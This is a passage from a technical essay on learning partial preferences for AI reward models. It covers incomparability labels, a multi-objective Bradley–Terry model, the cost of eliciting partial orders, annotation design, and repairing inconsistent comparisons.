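For a larger set, the likelihood contains one factor of this last form for every pair of kept options. For every rejected option v, it also contains the factor

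1 − (1 − w(o₁, v)) × (1 − w(o₂, v)) × …,

where o₁, o₂ and so on are the kept options. This is the probability that at least one of them beats v. The annotator does not have to say which one.

With s = 1 and the scores for helpfulness and caution as utilities, the model gives these probabilities:

| Pair | Utility differences | Keeps only the first | Keeps only the second | Keeps both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
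| A and B | (2, −2) | 2% | 2% | 96% |
| A+ and B | (3, −1) | 16% | 0.1% | 84% |
| A+ and A | (1, 1) | 71% | 3% | 27% |
| Two equal responses | (0, 0) | 25% | 25% | 50% |

The annotator usually keeps both A+ and B, even though A+ improves on A. With a single utility, w(x, y) and w(y, x) always add up to 1, so the annotator would never keep both. The model assumes that no two distinct options are equally good and, as the last row shows, it cannot distinguish an annotator who keeps both because they are equal from one who keeps both because they conflict.

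Benavoli and colleagues also estimate the number of utilities. They fit the model with one utility, then two, and so on, until its estimated ability to predict left-out choices stops improving. This method found the right number on four simulated datasets with two utilities and on five real datasets with three. In the simulations, larger sets of options made the utilities harder to learn because there were more kept options that might have beaten each rejected one.

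The five real datasets contain physical measurements, not human choices. One describes 3D-printed parts by their roughness, strength and elongation. The researchers treated three measurements as utilities and computed which options someone would keep if they rejected only dominated ones. Their model predicted 88% to 93% of the held-out choices. Models that required a winner for every pair scored 73% to 84% when a coin flip decided the conflicting pairs, and 80% to 93% when the option better on two of the three measurements won. Part of the gap in the coin-flip case probably comes from the test, because no model can predict a coin flip. So the method can recover several utilities when choices follow the dominance rule, but the study does not show that people's choices follow it.

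The dominance rule also limits which judgements the model can learn. According to *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024), a finite set of utilities can explain a choice function in this way exactly when it meets three conditions:

- Chernoff: an option that the annotator keeps from a large set is also kept from any smaller set that contains it.
- Expansion: an option that the annotator keeps from each of two sets is also kept from the two sets combined.
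- Aizerman: removing some of the rejected options does not lead the annotator to keep anything new.

In the example of the coin with two identical sides, the person's choices violate the second condition, because they reject "no bet" only when both bets are available. A model of this kind can't learn that at least one of the bets is better than "no bet".

### A separate label for incomparability

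In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) resolve the ambiguity about keeping both options by having the annotator choose from four labels. The annotator compares two trajectories, which are sequences of situations and actions, and labels the first as better, the second as better, the two as equally preferred (indifference), or the two as incomparable. The paper calls this approach comparison-based reinforcement learning. A language model's response also counts as a trajectory if each word is an action.

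The annotator has d utilities, one for each objective, and δ is the list of differences between the two trajectories on these utilities. A model of the annotator turns δ into a probability for each label. Drago and colleagues require four limits of any such model:

| What happens to the utility differences | Label that must become the most likely |
| --- | --- |
| All grow equally in favour of the first | first is better |
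| All grow equally in favour of the second | second is better |
| All shrink to zero | indifferent |
| All grow equally in size, but some favour the first and others the second | incomparable |

The last row separates this approach from the tie models. A bigger conflict must make "incomparable" more likely in the long run, and two equal trajectories must get a label other than "incomparable".

### Why the loss cannot be convex

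The Bradley–Terry loss is convex in the reward difference, meaning that its graph never bends downwards. An optimiser that moves steadily downhill on a convex loss cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the best one. But Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more objectives, no model that meets the four limits has a convex loss for every label.

The loss for pairs labelled "incomparable" is probably not convex. Suppose the differences between two responses are (x, −x), so that the first response's advantage in helpfulness equals its disadvantage in caution. "Incomparable" should be likely when x is far from 0 in either direction, and less likely when x is 0. The loss is minus the logarithm of this probability, so it should be low at both ends and higher in the middle, which is impossible for a convex function.

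The full proof has to rule out flat curves as well. It assumes that all four losses are convex and derives a contradiction:

1. At both ends of the line, "incomparable" must be the most likely of four labels, so its probability approaches a limit above 1/4 and its loss approaches a finite value. A convex function that levels off at both ends must be constant. "Incomparable" therefore has the same probability, p, everywhere on the line.
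2. At x = 0, "indifferent" must be more likely than "incomparable". The two probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, so p is below 1/2.
3. At both ends, "indifferent" must be less likely than p. If its probability approached a positive limit at one end, convexity would prevent that probability from falling on the way there. It would then be below p at x = 0 as well, which contradicts step 2. So its probability approaches zero at both ends.
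4. The two preference labels then share the remaining 1 − p at each end. This is more than 1/2, and each label must stay below p, so neither can approach zero. By the argument in step 1, both are constant too.
5. Since the other three labels are constant, so is "indifferent", and its probability must be zero everywhere. But it had to be the most likely label at x = 0.

This result matters less for language models than for theoretical guarantees, which often depend on finding the best possible fit. The loss of a neural reward model is already non-convex in the network's parameters, even with Bradley–Terry labels, and developers train such models anyway.

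### The multi-objective Bradley–Terry model

Drago and colleagues propose a model that meets the four limits. It scores each label and turns the scores into probabilities by the same rule as the coin-flip models.

| Label | Score |
| --- | --- |
| First is better | (δ₁ + … + δ_d) / 2 |
| Second is better | −(δ₁ + … + δ_d) / 2 |
| Indifferent | α |
| Incomparable | γ · √((δ₁ − m)² + … + (δ_d − m)²) + β |

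Here m is the average of the differences, so the square root measures how much the objectives disagree. The conflict sensitivity γ sets how strongly disagreement favors the label "incomparable", while α and β reflect how readily the annotator uses the last two labels. The model meets the four limits if α is positive, β is zero or negative, and γ is large enough. Any positive γ is large enough for two objectives, but for three it must exceed about 0.31. With one objective and no "incomparable" label, the formula reduces to Davidson's model of ties.

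For A against B, the differences are (2, −2) and their average is 0. Let γ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0. Both preference labels score 0, "indifferent" scores 0.5, and "incomparable" scores √(4 + 4) = 2.83. The probability of "incomparable" is therefore

e^2.83 / (e^0 + e^0 + e^0.5 + e^2.83) = 16.9 / 20.6 = 0.82.

The other pairs work in the same way:

| Pair | Utility differences | First is better | Second is better | Indifferent | Incomparable |
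| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | (2, −2) | 5% | 5% | 8% | 82% |
| A+ and B | (3, −1) | 13% | 2% | 8% | 78% |
| A− and B | (1, −3) | 2% | 13% | 8% | 78% |
| A+ and A | (1, 1) | 47% | 6% | 29% | 17% |
| Two equal responses | (0, 0) | 22% | 22% | 35% | 22% |

The model can therefore handle the chain that the tie models could not. B is usually incomparable with A+, A and A−, and the most likely label for A+ against A is a preference for A+. The differences between A and A− are the same as those between A+ and A, so the label probabilities are also the same.

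These settings can also lead the model to label two responses "incomparable" when one dominates the other. For example, if one response is 4 points more helpful than another and equally cautious, the model gives "incomparable" a probability of 65% and a preference for the dominant response only 28%. This happens because the square root measures how far apart the differences are, here 4 and 0, even when no objective favours the second response. With two objectives, keeping γ below about 0.71 ensures that a preference for the dominant response is more likely than "incomparable". At γ = 0.5, the dominant response has a 56% chance of being preferred, but the probability of "incomparable" for A against B falls to 53%. With four or more objectives, no value of γ meets both this requirement and the four limits.

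### What the labels reveal about the utilities

The theoretical guarantees assume that each utility is a weighted sum of k known features. If an optimiser finds the best fit to N labelled pairs, the error in the predicted label probabilities has an upper bound that shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. Halving the bound takes four times as many labels. It also grows in proportion to k and to d^1.5. (The measure of error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard distance between probability distributions.)

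Because the loss is not convex, an optimiser may find only a local minimum. The bound then has a second term that does not shrink with more data and grows with the share of pairs the annotator calls incomparable, so the guarantee is weakest for annotators who use that label most often. For two objectives, Drago and colleagues give a procedure that avoids local minima by solving a series of convex problems, but they leave an efficient method for three objectives open.

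The model can predict labels well without identifying the utilities. It uses only the sum of δ and the amount of disagreement in δ, and many different utilities therefore predict exactly the same labels. With sufficiently varied comparisons, the labels determine the sum of the utilities up to a constant. What else they determine depends on the number of objectives.

With two objectives, the labels do not determine which utility is helpfulness and which is caution, or the scale of the conflict between them. A difference of (2, −2) with γ = 1 gives the same probabilities as a difference of (4, −4) with γ = 0.5. Rescaling the conflict can change which responses appear to dominate. The difference between A+ and B is (3, −1) with γ = 1. If a developer fixes γ at 4 instead, the learned difference becomes (1.5, 0.5), which has the same sum and the same score for "incomparable". A+ now appears to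 dominate B, although the model still predicts that the annotator will call them incomparable. A system should therefore read the partial order from the predicted labels rather than the learned utilities.

With three or more objectives, a continuous family of rotations also leaves the labels unchanged. Suppose the third objective is brevity, and one response is 2 points more helpful than another, 2 points less cautious and equally brief. The label probabilities are the same as for a response that is 1.15 points better on both helpfulness and caution and 2.31 points worse on brevity, because both sets of differences add up to zero and contain the same total disagreement. The labels show that objectives conflict and by how much relative to γ, but not which ones. Other methods avoid this problem by asking annotators to compare responses on each objective separately, which takes more work.

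The learned utilities can still guide a policy. Maximizing their plain sum gives the same policy as maximizing the plain sum of the true utilities. With two objectives and γ at or above its true value, any policy that is best for some weighting of the learned utilities is also best for some weighting of the true ones. If γ is too high, though, the learned utilities recover only policies for fairly equal weightings. With three objectives, policies for very unequal weightings may be only approximately undominated.

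All of this assumes the developer knows the number of objectives. Drago and colleagues consider this reasonable because a developer has to tell annotators which criteria to judge. Estimating the number from the labels is possible in principle, but finding the smallest number of utilities that fits a given partial order is computationally hard.

### The evidence so far

The only experiment with the model is a small simulation. An agent moves around a grid of 25 cells for 20 steps and has up to three objectives: reaching a target in the bottom right corner, staying near the top row and keeping away from obstacles. A simulated expert labelled 5,000 pairs of paths in each of ten runs. With two objectives, the learned rewards closely matched the true ones, apart from a constant and the order of the objectives. With three, part of the penalty for obstacles showed up in the other two learned rewards,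 as expected from the result about rotations.

The simulated expert followed the multi-objective Bradley–Terry model exactly, and the researchers set γ to its true value. The experiment therefore illustrates the theory but does not test whether people use the four labels as the model predicts. Drago and colleagues cite some support from psychology. Tversky and Shafir found in 1992 that people put off decisions more often when the options conflict. In a 2022 experiment, people who could defer made more consistent choices than people who could not.

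The conflict model fitted the kidney data poorly, but it was cruder than this one. Repeating that study with four labels instead of a coin flip would be a fairer test. If the new model is right, people should label two similar patients "indifferent" and should use "incomparable" more often as the trade-off between patients grows.

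## How many questions does it take to elicit partial preferences?

Learning a partial order usually takes more answers than learning a complete ranking, because finding out that an annotator cannot compare two responses reveals little about any other pair. The number of extra answers depends on how many responses cannot be ranked against each other, and on whether the system needs the whole order or only enough of it to choose a reply.

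### Sorting a thousand responses

An annotator who can rank every pair of responses can produce a full ranking without comparing every pair. Merge sort sorts each half of a list, then merges the halves by repeatedly comparing the best response left in each. This takes about n log₂ n comparisons for n responses. For 1,000 responses, that is just under 10,000 comparisons, out of 499,500 possible pairs.

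In a partial order, the count also depends on the width w, the size of the largest set of mutually unranked responses. *Sorting and Selection in Posets* (Daskalakis, Karp and colleagues, 2007) gives an algorithm that takes on the order of n(log n + w) comparisons, and shows that no algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The algorithm adds responses one at a time to a set of chains, which are lists where each response beats the next. In each chain, it searches for the worst response that beats the new one and the best response that the new one beats. These positions determine how the new response compares with all the others. A partial order of width w always fits into w chains, so the algorithm may have to search w chains for each new response, while a complete ranking has only one.

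The algorithm never needs more than 2n log₂ n + 8wn + 2w log₂ w comparisons. For 1,000 responses, this gives:

| Width w | Most comparisons for the full order | Share of all pairs | Most comparisons for the undominated responses only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 27,900 | 6% | 1,000 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 20% | 10,000 |
| 50 | 420,500 | 84% | 50,000 |

These limits are for the worst case, and the ones for the full order are loose. At width 1, the limit is nearly three times the number of questions merge sort needs.

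The last column comes from a simpler procedure that keeps a list of candidates. It compares each new response with the candidates and discards the response if one of them beats it. Otherwise the response joins the list, and any candidate it beats drops out. The candidates are mutually unranked, so there are never more than w of them. With the sleeping-tablet responses in the order A, A+, B, C, D, the procedure makes five of the ten possible comparisons and ends with A+, B and D.

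A width of 50 is not extreme. If helpfulness and caution scores were independent and annotators endorsed only comparisons by dominance, the width of 1,000 responses would be close to 60, but on average only seven or eight would be undominated. If the responses came in random order, finding these with the candidate list would take at most about 6,500 comparisons on average, fewer than merge sort needs for a complete ranking. A developer could therefore find the undominated responses even when eliciting the full partial order would take far too many comparisons.

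### What an "incomparable" answer rules out

If A+ beats A and A beats C, transitivity implies that A+ beats C, so there is no need to ask about that pair. "Incomparable" answers don't combine in this way. A+ is incomparable with B, and B is incomparable with A, but A+ beats A.

An "incomparable" answer rules out some possibilities. A+ beats A and is incomparable with B, so A cannot beat B, because A+ would then beat B too. But B might still beat A or be incomparable with it, so the annotator still has to compare them.

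"Incomparable" answers are also uninformative when they are common. Suppose 1,000 responses form ten chains of equal length, with no rankings between chains. As Daskalakis and colleagues point out, a question about a random pair will then get the answer "incomparable" about 90% of the time. Such a question yields 0.57 bits of information on average, whereas the first question about a complete ranking yields one bit. With 50 chains, the average falls to 0.16 bits.

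### Inferring the strength of preferences

Even a fully elicited partial order sometimes doesn't settle a choice. If one reply suits a child and another suits a doctor, a system that doesn't know which of them is asking needs to know how much better each reply is for the person it suits. *Information efficient learning of complexly structured preferences* (Jansen, Blocher and colleagues, 2021) presents two procedures for eliciting both a person's preferences between outcomes and their relative strength. Ten outcomes form only 45 pairs, but asking directly which preferences are stronger could take 4,950 questions, so both procedures ask only about pairs of outcomes and infer the strengths.

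The first procedure, time elicitation, measures how long the person thinks:

1. Show the person two outcomes. The person says that one is better, that they are equally good or that they are incomparable.
2. If the person prefers one, record how long the answer took.
3. Give all equally good pairs the same maximum time, and leave incomparable pairs out.
4. Treat one preference as stronger than another if the person reached it faster.

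The procedure recovers the true preferences and their strengths if the person answers every pair truthfully and three conditions hold. Stronger preferences must always take less time, equally strong ones must take exactly the same time, and only equally good pairs may take the maximum time. If the person answers only some pairs, the procedure recovers part of the preferences correctly.

A shorter version skips pairs that transitivity settles and calculates their response times instead of measuring them. It assumes that the reciprocals of the times add. If someone takes 2 seconds to prefer X to Y and 3 seconds to prefer Y to Z, they would take 1 / (1/2 + 1/3) = 1.2 seconds to prefer X to Z. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption. For language-model responses, even the basic version seems doubtful, because response time also depends on text length and the annotator's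 reading speed.

In the second procedure, label elicitation, the person grades the strength of each preference from 1 to r. Other labels cover "equally good", "incomparable" and "better, but I cannot say by how much". The results are correct, though possibly incomplete, if the person labels truthfully and a higher grade always means a stronger preference. To recover every difference in strength, there must also be enough grades to separate them all, and the person must use every grade before giving two different strengths the same one. The proof uses n² + 1 grades for n outcomes. Eight outcomes would therefore need 65 grades, which hardly anyone could apply consistently. An alternative is to use a few grades and then repeat the exercise among preferences that received the same grade. With three grades and eight outcomes, this could take up to 32 rounds.

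### Stopping once the choice is clear

A system rarely needs all of this information to make one decision. Jansen and colleagues give an example with eight outcomes, and so 28 pairs, in which a person chooses between two options. Each option leads to a different outcome in each of four equally likely situations. The first option gives the better outcome in two situations, with preferences graded 3 and 2. The second gives the better outcome in the other two, with preferences graded 2 and 1. The first option's larger gain outweighs its larger loss, and its smaller gain outweighs its smaller loss. It therefore has the higher expected utility whatever the exact utilities are, so four answers are enough to make the choice.

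With a third option and questions in random order, a simulated person typically had to answer 14 questions. Using data from 100 earlier simulated users to choose the questions reduced this to 12.

A system can also stop asking questions before it is certain of the best choice, if it could lose only a little by choosing wrongly. The regret of a response is the difference between its value and that of the best available response. Its maximum regret is the largest regret it could have under any utility function that fits the answers so far. The minimax-regret rule picks the response with the smallest maximum regret, and *RIGA* (2023) describes the usual procedure of asking questions until that regret falls below a chosen tolerance.

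For the sleeping-tablet responses, let w now be the weight on helpfulness, which could be anywhere between 0 and 1, and set the tolerance at 0.25. If w is 0, B is worth 3 and A+ is worth 2, so choosing A+ could lose 1 point. Choosing B could lose 3 points and choosing D could lose 2, so A+ is the minimax-regret choice. The system then asks two questions:

| Question | What the answer depends on | Annotator's answer | Weights still possible | Maximum regret of A+ |
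| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None yet | | | 0 to 1 | 1 |
| Is a response scored (2, 2) better than one scored (1, 3)? | whether w is above 0.5 | cannot compare | 0 to 1 | 1 |
| Is a response scored (2, 2) better than one scored (1, 2.25)? | whether w is above 0.2 | yes | 0.2 to 1 | 0.2 |

After the second answer, the worst case for A+ is a weight of 0.2, where B is worth 2.6 and A+ 2.4. The system can stop asking questions and send A+. The annotator may still be unable to rank A+ against B, because B is worth more at weights between 0.2 and 0.25. The highest weight the annotator would accept is also still unknown, but it can't change the choice.

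*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012) suggests treating "I'm not sure" as near-equality. Here, that would lead the system to conclude after the first answer that w is close to 0.5, and to send A+ with an apparent regret of zero. But an annotator who accepts a range of weights on both sides of 0.5 would give the same answer, and if that range extended to 0, A+ could be a full point worse than B.

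Regan and Boutilier tested regret-based questioning on 20 simulated decision problems, each with 50 unknown rewards. Each question asked whether one reward was at least a certain value. The system found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average, and a near-optimal one after fewer than 50. It did so while leaving most of the rewards uncertain; their ranges of possible values still added up to 68% of the original total. A strategy that always halved the widest range cut the total to 16% but reduced regret more slowly.

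The simulated users had exact rewards and answered without errors. When a person's own preferences have gaps, more questions may never bring the regret below the tolerance. If an annotator really accepts every weight from 0 to 1, the maximum regret of A+ will stay at 1. The system therefore needs a second stopping rule, such as stopping when the annotator answers "cannot compare" to every remaining useful question. It can then shortlist responses or defer to the user.

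### Spending a limited annotation budget

Assumptions about what people value can save far more questions than a better sorting method. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) asked 26 people to compare the overall results of possible transplant policies on six measures, such as years of life gained and the distance donor hearts travel. The researchers assumed that each person's utility is a weighted sum of these measures. Their algorithm needed an average of about 40 questions per person (range 17 to 74) to choose among millions of possible sets of weights.

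The learned weights predicted 80% of each person's clear preferences on ten further questions. This is good for so few answers, but the method assumes that everyone has one exact set of weights, and therefore a complete ranking. Zilberstein and colleagues also prove that if the only assumption about utilities is that more of each measure is never worse, the information needed to find the best option for just two people can grow exponentially with the number of measures.

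Choosing the pairs more carefully can also save questions. In RLHF, developers often pair responses at random. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, 2025) compares eight ways of choosing pairs and scoring the results, using simulated answers about 100 items. The best method for limited budgets, Swiss InfoGain, works in rounds like a chess tournament and picks the pairs whose outcomes are hardest to predict. It needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average, while a Bradley–Terry model trained on random pairs needed more than 17,500 to do better.

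The simulated annotators could declare a tie but could not answer "incomparable", and each item had a single hidden value. With real annotators, this method could waste questions on pairs they cannot rank. It selects pairs with a predicted probability near 50%, and if a person's values conflict, the probability may stay near 50% no matter how many times they are asked.

In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) have a robot ask about what earlier teaching left unclear. The robot first learns from demonstrations, for example of how to carry a cup of coffee. It then works out which features the person neglected, such as the distance to people nearby, and discards what the demonstrations seemed to show about them, so its later questions focus on those features. It can also tell the person which feature to consider.

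In simulations, the changed starting point improved the robot's results by 13% after five questions and 11% after ten, compared with standard active learning. In a study with 12 people, the changed starting point and the explanations each helped the robot learn the intended reward, and using both helped more. The explanations also made the questions easier to answer.

Here too, people could not answer "incomparable" or declare a tie. Focusing on one feature makes a comparison easier partly by removing the trade-off. An annotator who considers only caution can easily rank B above A+, but that ranking does not show how much helpfulness they would give up for caution. In Merker and colleagues' simulations with one neglected feature, explanations helped at first, but the results later declined because the answers did not show how to balance that feature against the others. One participant was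 also unsure how much priority to give the feature.

### Designing the "cannot compare" option

An annotation form needs to distinguish equality from incomparability. Participants in the heart study could press "Too close to call", which the researchers interpreted as equality or near-equality. They pressed it for only 12 of the 260 further questions, or about 5%, far less often than people in the first kidney study flipped a coin. The studies asked about different things, so the button's wording may not explain the difference. But "too close to call" poorly describes a choice between two policies that differ greatly and whose advantages a person cannot weigh against each other.

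Clearer instructions could use the small-improvement test to define "equally good" as applying only to pairs where a slight improvement to either response would settle the choice. A form could also apply the test directly: when an annotator declines to choose, it could repeat the question with one response slightly improved. If annotators declined on 30% of pairs, this would add 30 questions for every 100 pairs.

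A fourth label need not slow down every answer. The form could first offer "first", "second" and "neither is better", then ask only annotators who choose "neither is better" whether the responses are equal or incomparable. Annotators with a clear preference would see three options, the same number as on a form that adds only a tie.

Annotators may also decline because it saves effort, especially if they earn a fixed amount per answer. Developers could remove some of this incentive by asking everyone who declines which response they would pick if they had to. This would also record the leanings that many people in the kidney study seemed to have, which developers could store separately from endorsed preferences.

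Developers could also include check pairs in which one response is a copy of the other with an obvious error corrected. An annotator who declines on these is probably not reading carefully. Someone who declines at random 20% of the time has an 89% chance of declining on at least one of ten check pairs. However, a longer questionnaire may lead more people to quit. Those who gave up on the heart study quit after about eight questions on average.

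The content of a question also affects what its answer means. A one-step hypothetical briefly describes a situation so that someone imagines it and forms a single preference. An example is whether a reply about sleeping tablets should give the maximum dose before or after the warning. But to decide whether an assistant should answer medical questions at all, a person might weigh access to doctors, the risk of overdose and respect for adults' choices. The answer is the result of that reasoning, and someone else with the same simple preferences might combine them differently.

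Simple questions should therefore produce fewer "cannot compare" answers and make it easier to see what each answer depends on. They are less useful for learning how people combine their preferences, so a developer would still need some questions that involve trade-offs. The developer would have to expect annotators to decline some of those.

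## How can inconsistent answers be found and repaired?

An annotator who compares three or more responses to the same prompt can contradict themselves, whether or not they sometimes decline to choose. A program can find these contradictions quickly. Repairing them is harder, because the developer has to decide which answers to give up.

### Cycles

Strict comparisons form a directed graph, with a point for each response and an arrow from the better response to the worse one in each comparison. The answers are contradictory if the arrows form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. A program can check for cycles by repeatedly removing a response that no remaining response beats. If it can remove them all, there is no cycle, and the order of removal is a linear extension (a complete ranking consistent with every comparison). Otherwise, every remaining response loses to another remaining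 one, so repeatedly stepping from a response to one that beats it must eventually return to a response already visited, which completes a cycle. The program handles each comparison once, so its running time grows linearly with the number of responses and comparisons.

Checking "equally good" and "cannot compare" labels takes extra steps. The program first merges responses that the annotator called equally good. A strict preference between two responses in a merged group is also a contradiction. A "cannot compare" label conflicts with the other answers if a chain of comparisons connects the two responses, so the program has to search the graph once for each such label.

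Language models produce cycles when they act as annotators. In *Voting with the Graph*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had models compare all six pairs of four responses to each prompt. GPT-5.2 produced a cycle on 5% of prompts and DeepSeek-V3.2 on 8.2%. An annotator who flipped a coin for every pair would produce a cycle on 62.5% of prompts, because only 24 of the 64 possible sets of answers correspond to a ranking.

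Another measure is the smallest share of comparisons whose removal would leave no cycle. It cannot exceed 50%, since either a ranking or its reverse agrees with at least half of the comparisons. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) estimates this share for models choosing between names. It was about 28% for the two least consistent prompt wordings, one of which asked which name the model would "personally endorse".

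### Contradictions without a cycle

Someone who accepts both (1, −2) and (−2, 1) on a coin toss creates no cycle, because each answer only ranks a different bet above not betting. But the two bets together lose 1 whichever way the coin lands. Finding such combinations takes a linear programme, which minimises or maximises a weighted sum subject to linear constraints. Nakharutai, Troffaes and Caiado (2018), in *Improved linear programming methods for checking avoiding sure loss*, give the standard version for accepted gambles f₁, …, fₙ:

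minimise α, subject to λ₁f₁(s) + … + λₙfₙ(s) ≤ α in every state s, with every λ at least 0.

Each λ is the number of units of a gamble that the person takes on, and α is the most the combination can pay. Taking nothing gives α = 0, so the minimum is never above zero. If it is below zero, some combination loses in every state. Doubling that combination doubles the loss, so the minimum is either zero or unbounded. The program can therefore stop as soon as it finds a negative value. For the two bets, λ₁ = λ₂ = 1 gives α = −1.

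Every linear programme has a dual, a second programme built from the same numbers. Here the dual problem is to find probabilities of the states that give every accepted gamble an average payoff of at least zero. If such probabilities exist, every combination of accepted gambles also averages at least zero, so none can lose in every state. If they don't exist, duality guarantees that some combination loses in every state. The first bet averages at least zero only if the probability of heads is at least 2/3, and the second only if it is at most 1/3, so no probability fits both.

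This test misses partial losses, which the coherence axioms also forbid. Someone who accepts (−1, 0) passes, because the gamble's average payoff is zero if heads has zero probability. A stricter test finds the largest δ for which every probability and every average payoff can be at least δ. The answers are coherent only if this δ is above zero.

For scored responses, the criteria replace the states and their weights replace the probabilities. Suppose an annotator prefers a response scored (3, 1) for helpfulness and caution to one scored (2, 3), and one scored (1, 4) to one scored (3, 3). The differences are again (1, −2) and (−2, 1), so no weighting fits both answers, although the four responses form no cycle. The annotator may not have made a mistake, since they might care a great deal about reaching a caution score of 4, which a weighted sum can't express. Failing the test means that the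 answers don't fit the model, and either could be wrong.

For texts without scores, Jansen and colleagues call a set of answers consistent if some utility function fits all the preferences and all the judgements about their strength. If there are no judgements of strength, this just means that the preferences contain no cycle. Judgements of strength can make a contradiction harder to see. For example, an annotator might say that P improves on Q by more than X improves on Y, and that Q improves on R by more than Y improves on Z, but that X improves on Z by more than P improves on R. No utility function fits these answers, because the first two judgements together imply that P improves on R by more than X improves on Z.

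### Finding the answers responsible

When the test fails, the answers with positive multipliers are responsible. The losing combination in the three-runner race used 23 units of f, 11 of g and 10 of m, so all three answers contribute to the loss. Any two of them are consistent, so withdrawing any one is enough. An inconsistent set that becomes consistent when any one answer is removed is called irreducibly inconsistent. With scores on two criteria, these sets contain at most two answers, because each answer only sets an upper or lower limit on one weight.

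A long questionnaire may contain several of these sets, which can overlap. Mousseau, Figueira and colleagues (2003), in *Resolving inconsistencies among constraints on the parameters of an MCDA model*, check for contradictions after every answer, so any contradiction must involve the newest one. Withdrawing that answer always restores consistency, but it may be the one the person is surest of. Their program therefore keeps the newest answer and uses an on/off variable for each older one to find the fewest that must be withdrawn. It then rules out that solution and searches for the next. In their example with eight constraints, the person could withdraw the eighth, or the first and second, or the second and third, or the third through sixth. The person chooses among these options, because they might rather give up two unimportant answers than one important one.

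### Easy and hard repairs

One simple repair is to repeat only the questions whose answers contradict each other. In the kidney experiment, people gave their usual answer about 87% of the time on contested pairs. If repeated answers are independent, the majority of three will match the usual answer about 95% of the time. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a similar approach to building a preference dataset, in which developers focus labelling on comparisons that are hard to fit into a single order with a Bradley–Terry model.

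But some cycles arise without careless answers. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues that a model may switch between several coherent rankings. Suppose it sometimes ranks A over B over C, and sometimes B over C over A. When asked about each pair, it can then choose A over B, B over C and C over A. Deleting one of these answers would hide that the model has two rankings. A multi-utility representation would keep both and rank only B over C, the one pair on which they agree.

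If a developer has to delete answers, it seems natural to delete as few as possible. Finding the fewest deletions is NP-hard, so probably no method can solve every large case quickly. Small cases are easy, since eight responses have only 40,320 possible rankings and a program can try them all. For larger sets, Liu and colleagues use a greedy method from 1993. It moves responses that nothing beats to the front of the ranking and responses that beat nothing to the back. When there are neither, it moves the response with the most wins minus losses to the front. It then deletes every comparison that goes against the ranking. With up to eight responses, this takes less than a millisecond.

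Fast methods can't guarantee a good repair on every large set. Bhangale and Khot (2022) proved that it is NP-hard to guarantee keeping more than two-thirds as many comparisons as the best repair would. If whole responses are removed instead, it is NP-hard to guarantee removing at most about 1.36 times as many as necessary, according to *Hardness of Vertex Deletion and Project Scheduling* (2013).

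Deleting the fewest answers can also be the wrong aim if some are more reliable than others. *TadA-Bench* (2026), a protein-engineering benchmark, combines comparisons from 31 rounds of experiments and weights each one by its reliability. It uses a greedy method to keep the total deleted weight low, because minimizing that weight is just as hard as minimizing the number of deletions. An easier rule is to delete every answer below a confidence threshold and raise the threshold until no cycle remains. Each threshold needs only one cycle check, but the rule also deletes uncertain answers that contradict nothing.

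Weakening an answer can be better than deleting it. *Dealing with inconsistent judgments in multiple criteria sorting models* (Mousseau, Dias and Figueira, 2006) gives an example in which a person assigns 11 options to ordered categories, and a repair may change "category 5" to "category 4 or 5". The example has 11 minimal repairs. The first removes the fewest constraints, but it changes the one assignment that the person is absolutely confident about. No repair changes only the assignments the person is least confident about, so the program next offers repairs that also change those made with middling confidence.

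A developer can repair inconsistent pairwise comparisons by changing a strict preference to "unranked", but changing one answer is not always enough. Suppose an annotator prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and the developer marks C and A as unranked. The other two answers still imply that A beats C, the opposite of what the annotator said. Marking all three pairs as unranked avoids this. In general, a program can find each group of responses connected by cycles and leave the responses within it unranked relative to each other, while keeping the comparisons between groups. This takes linear time and never creates a new contradiction.

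The cautious repair can lose a lot of information because of one mistake. Suppose an annotator compares all 45 pairs of ten responses and follows a single ranking, except for saying that the worst response beats the best. Every response is then in the same group, so the cautious repair discards all 45 answers when deleting one would do. A reasonable compromise is to find all the smallest repairs and keep only the comparisons shared by the resulting rankings. In the first example, the only smallest repair is to delete the mistaken answer. The three-response cycle has three smallest repairs, and their rankings have no comparison in common, so all three pairs become unranked. Finding all the smallest repairs is at least as hard as finding one, so this compromise is practical only for fairly small sets.

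### What a scalar reward model does with a contradiction

A scalar reward model fitted to the cycle A over B, B over C and C over A gives all three responses the same reward. It predicts a 50% chance of either response being preferred in each pair, with an average loss of 0.69. Annotators who split evenly on all three pairs would produce the same rewards and loss. A developer who looks only at the fitted model therefore can't tell three definite but contradictory answers from three even splits.

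*Back to Blackwell* (2026) concludes that standard preference fine-tuning is "fundamentally unequipped" to handle intransitive preferences robustly. That seems right for the fitted model, but a developer can check the labels for cycles before training. The pipeline in *Skywork-Reward-V2* filters out conflicting labels, although it then fits a Bradley–Terry model as a "smooth surrogate" for the rest.

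It is less clear how much the averaging hurts in practice. Liu and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen3-14B on a model's comparisons. For one, they removed cycles from the comparisons. For the other, they converted the comparisons to Elo ratings, which smooth contradictions in much the same way as Bradley–Terry rewards. The cycle-free version scored 52.9 on Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended answers, and the Elo version scored 52.0, each with an uncertainty of 1.1. The cycle-free version also did slightly better on most of the other measures. But both methods give each response a single score, so the experiment tests whether removing contradictions helps, not whether using partial orders does.

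### Is consistency too cheap?

An annotator who always answers "cannot compare" never creates a cycle. Nakharutai and colleagues describe the equivalent for gambles, a person who never pays more for a gamble than the least it could return. This person is coherent, but their answers give no information about which states are likely. Allowing abstention could therefore make annotators look more consistent without improving their judgements.

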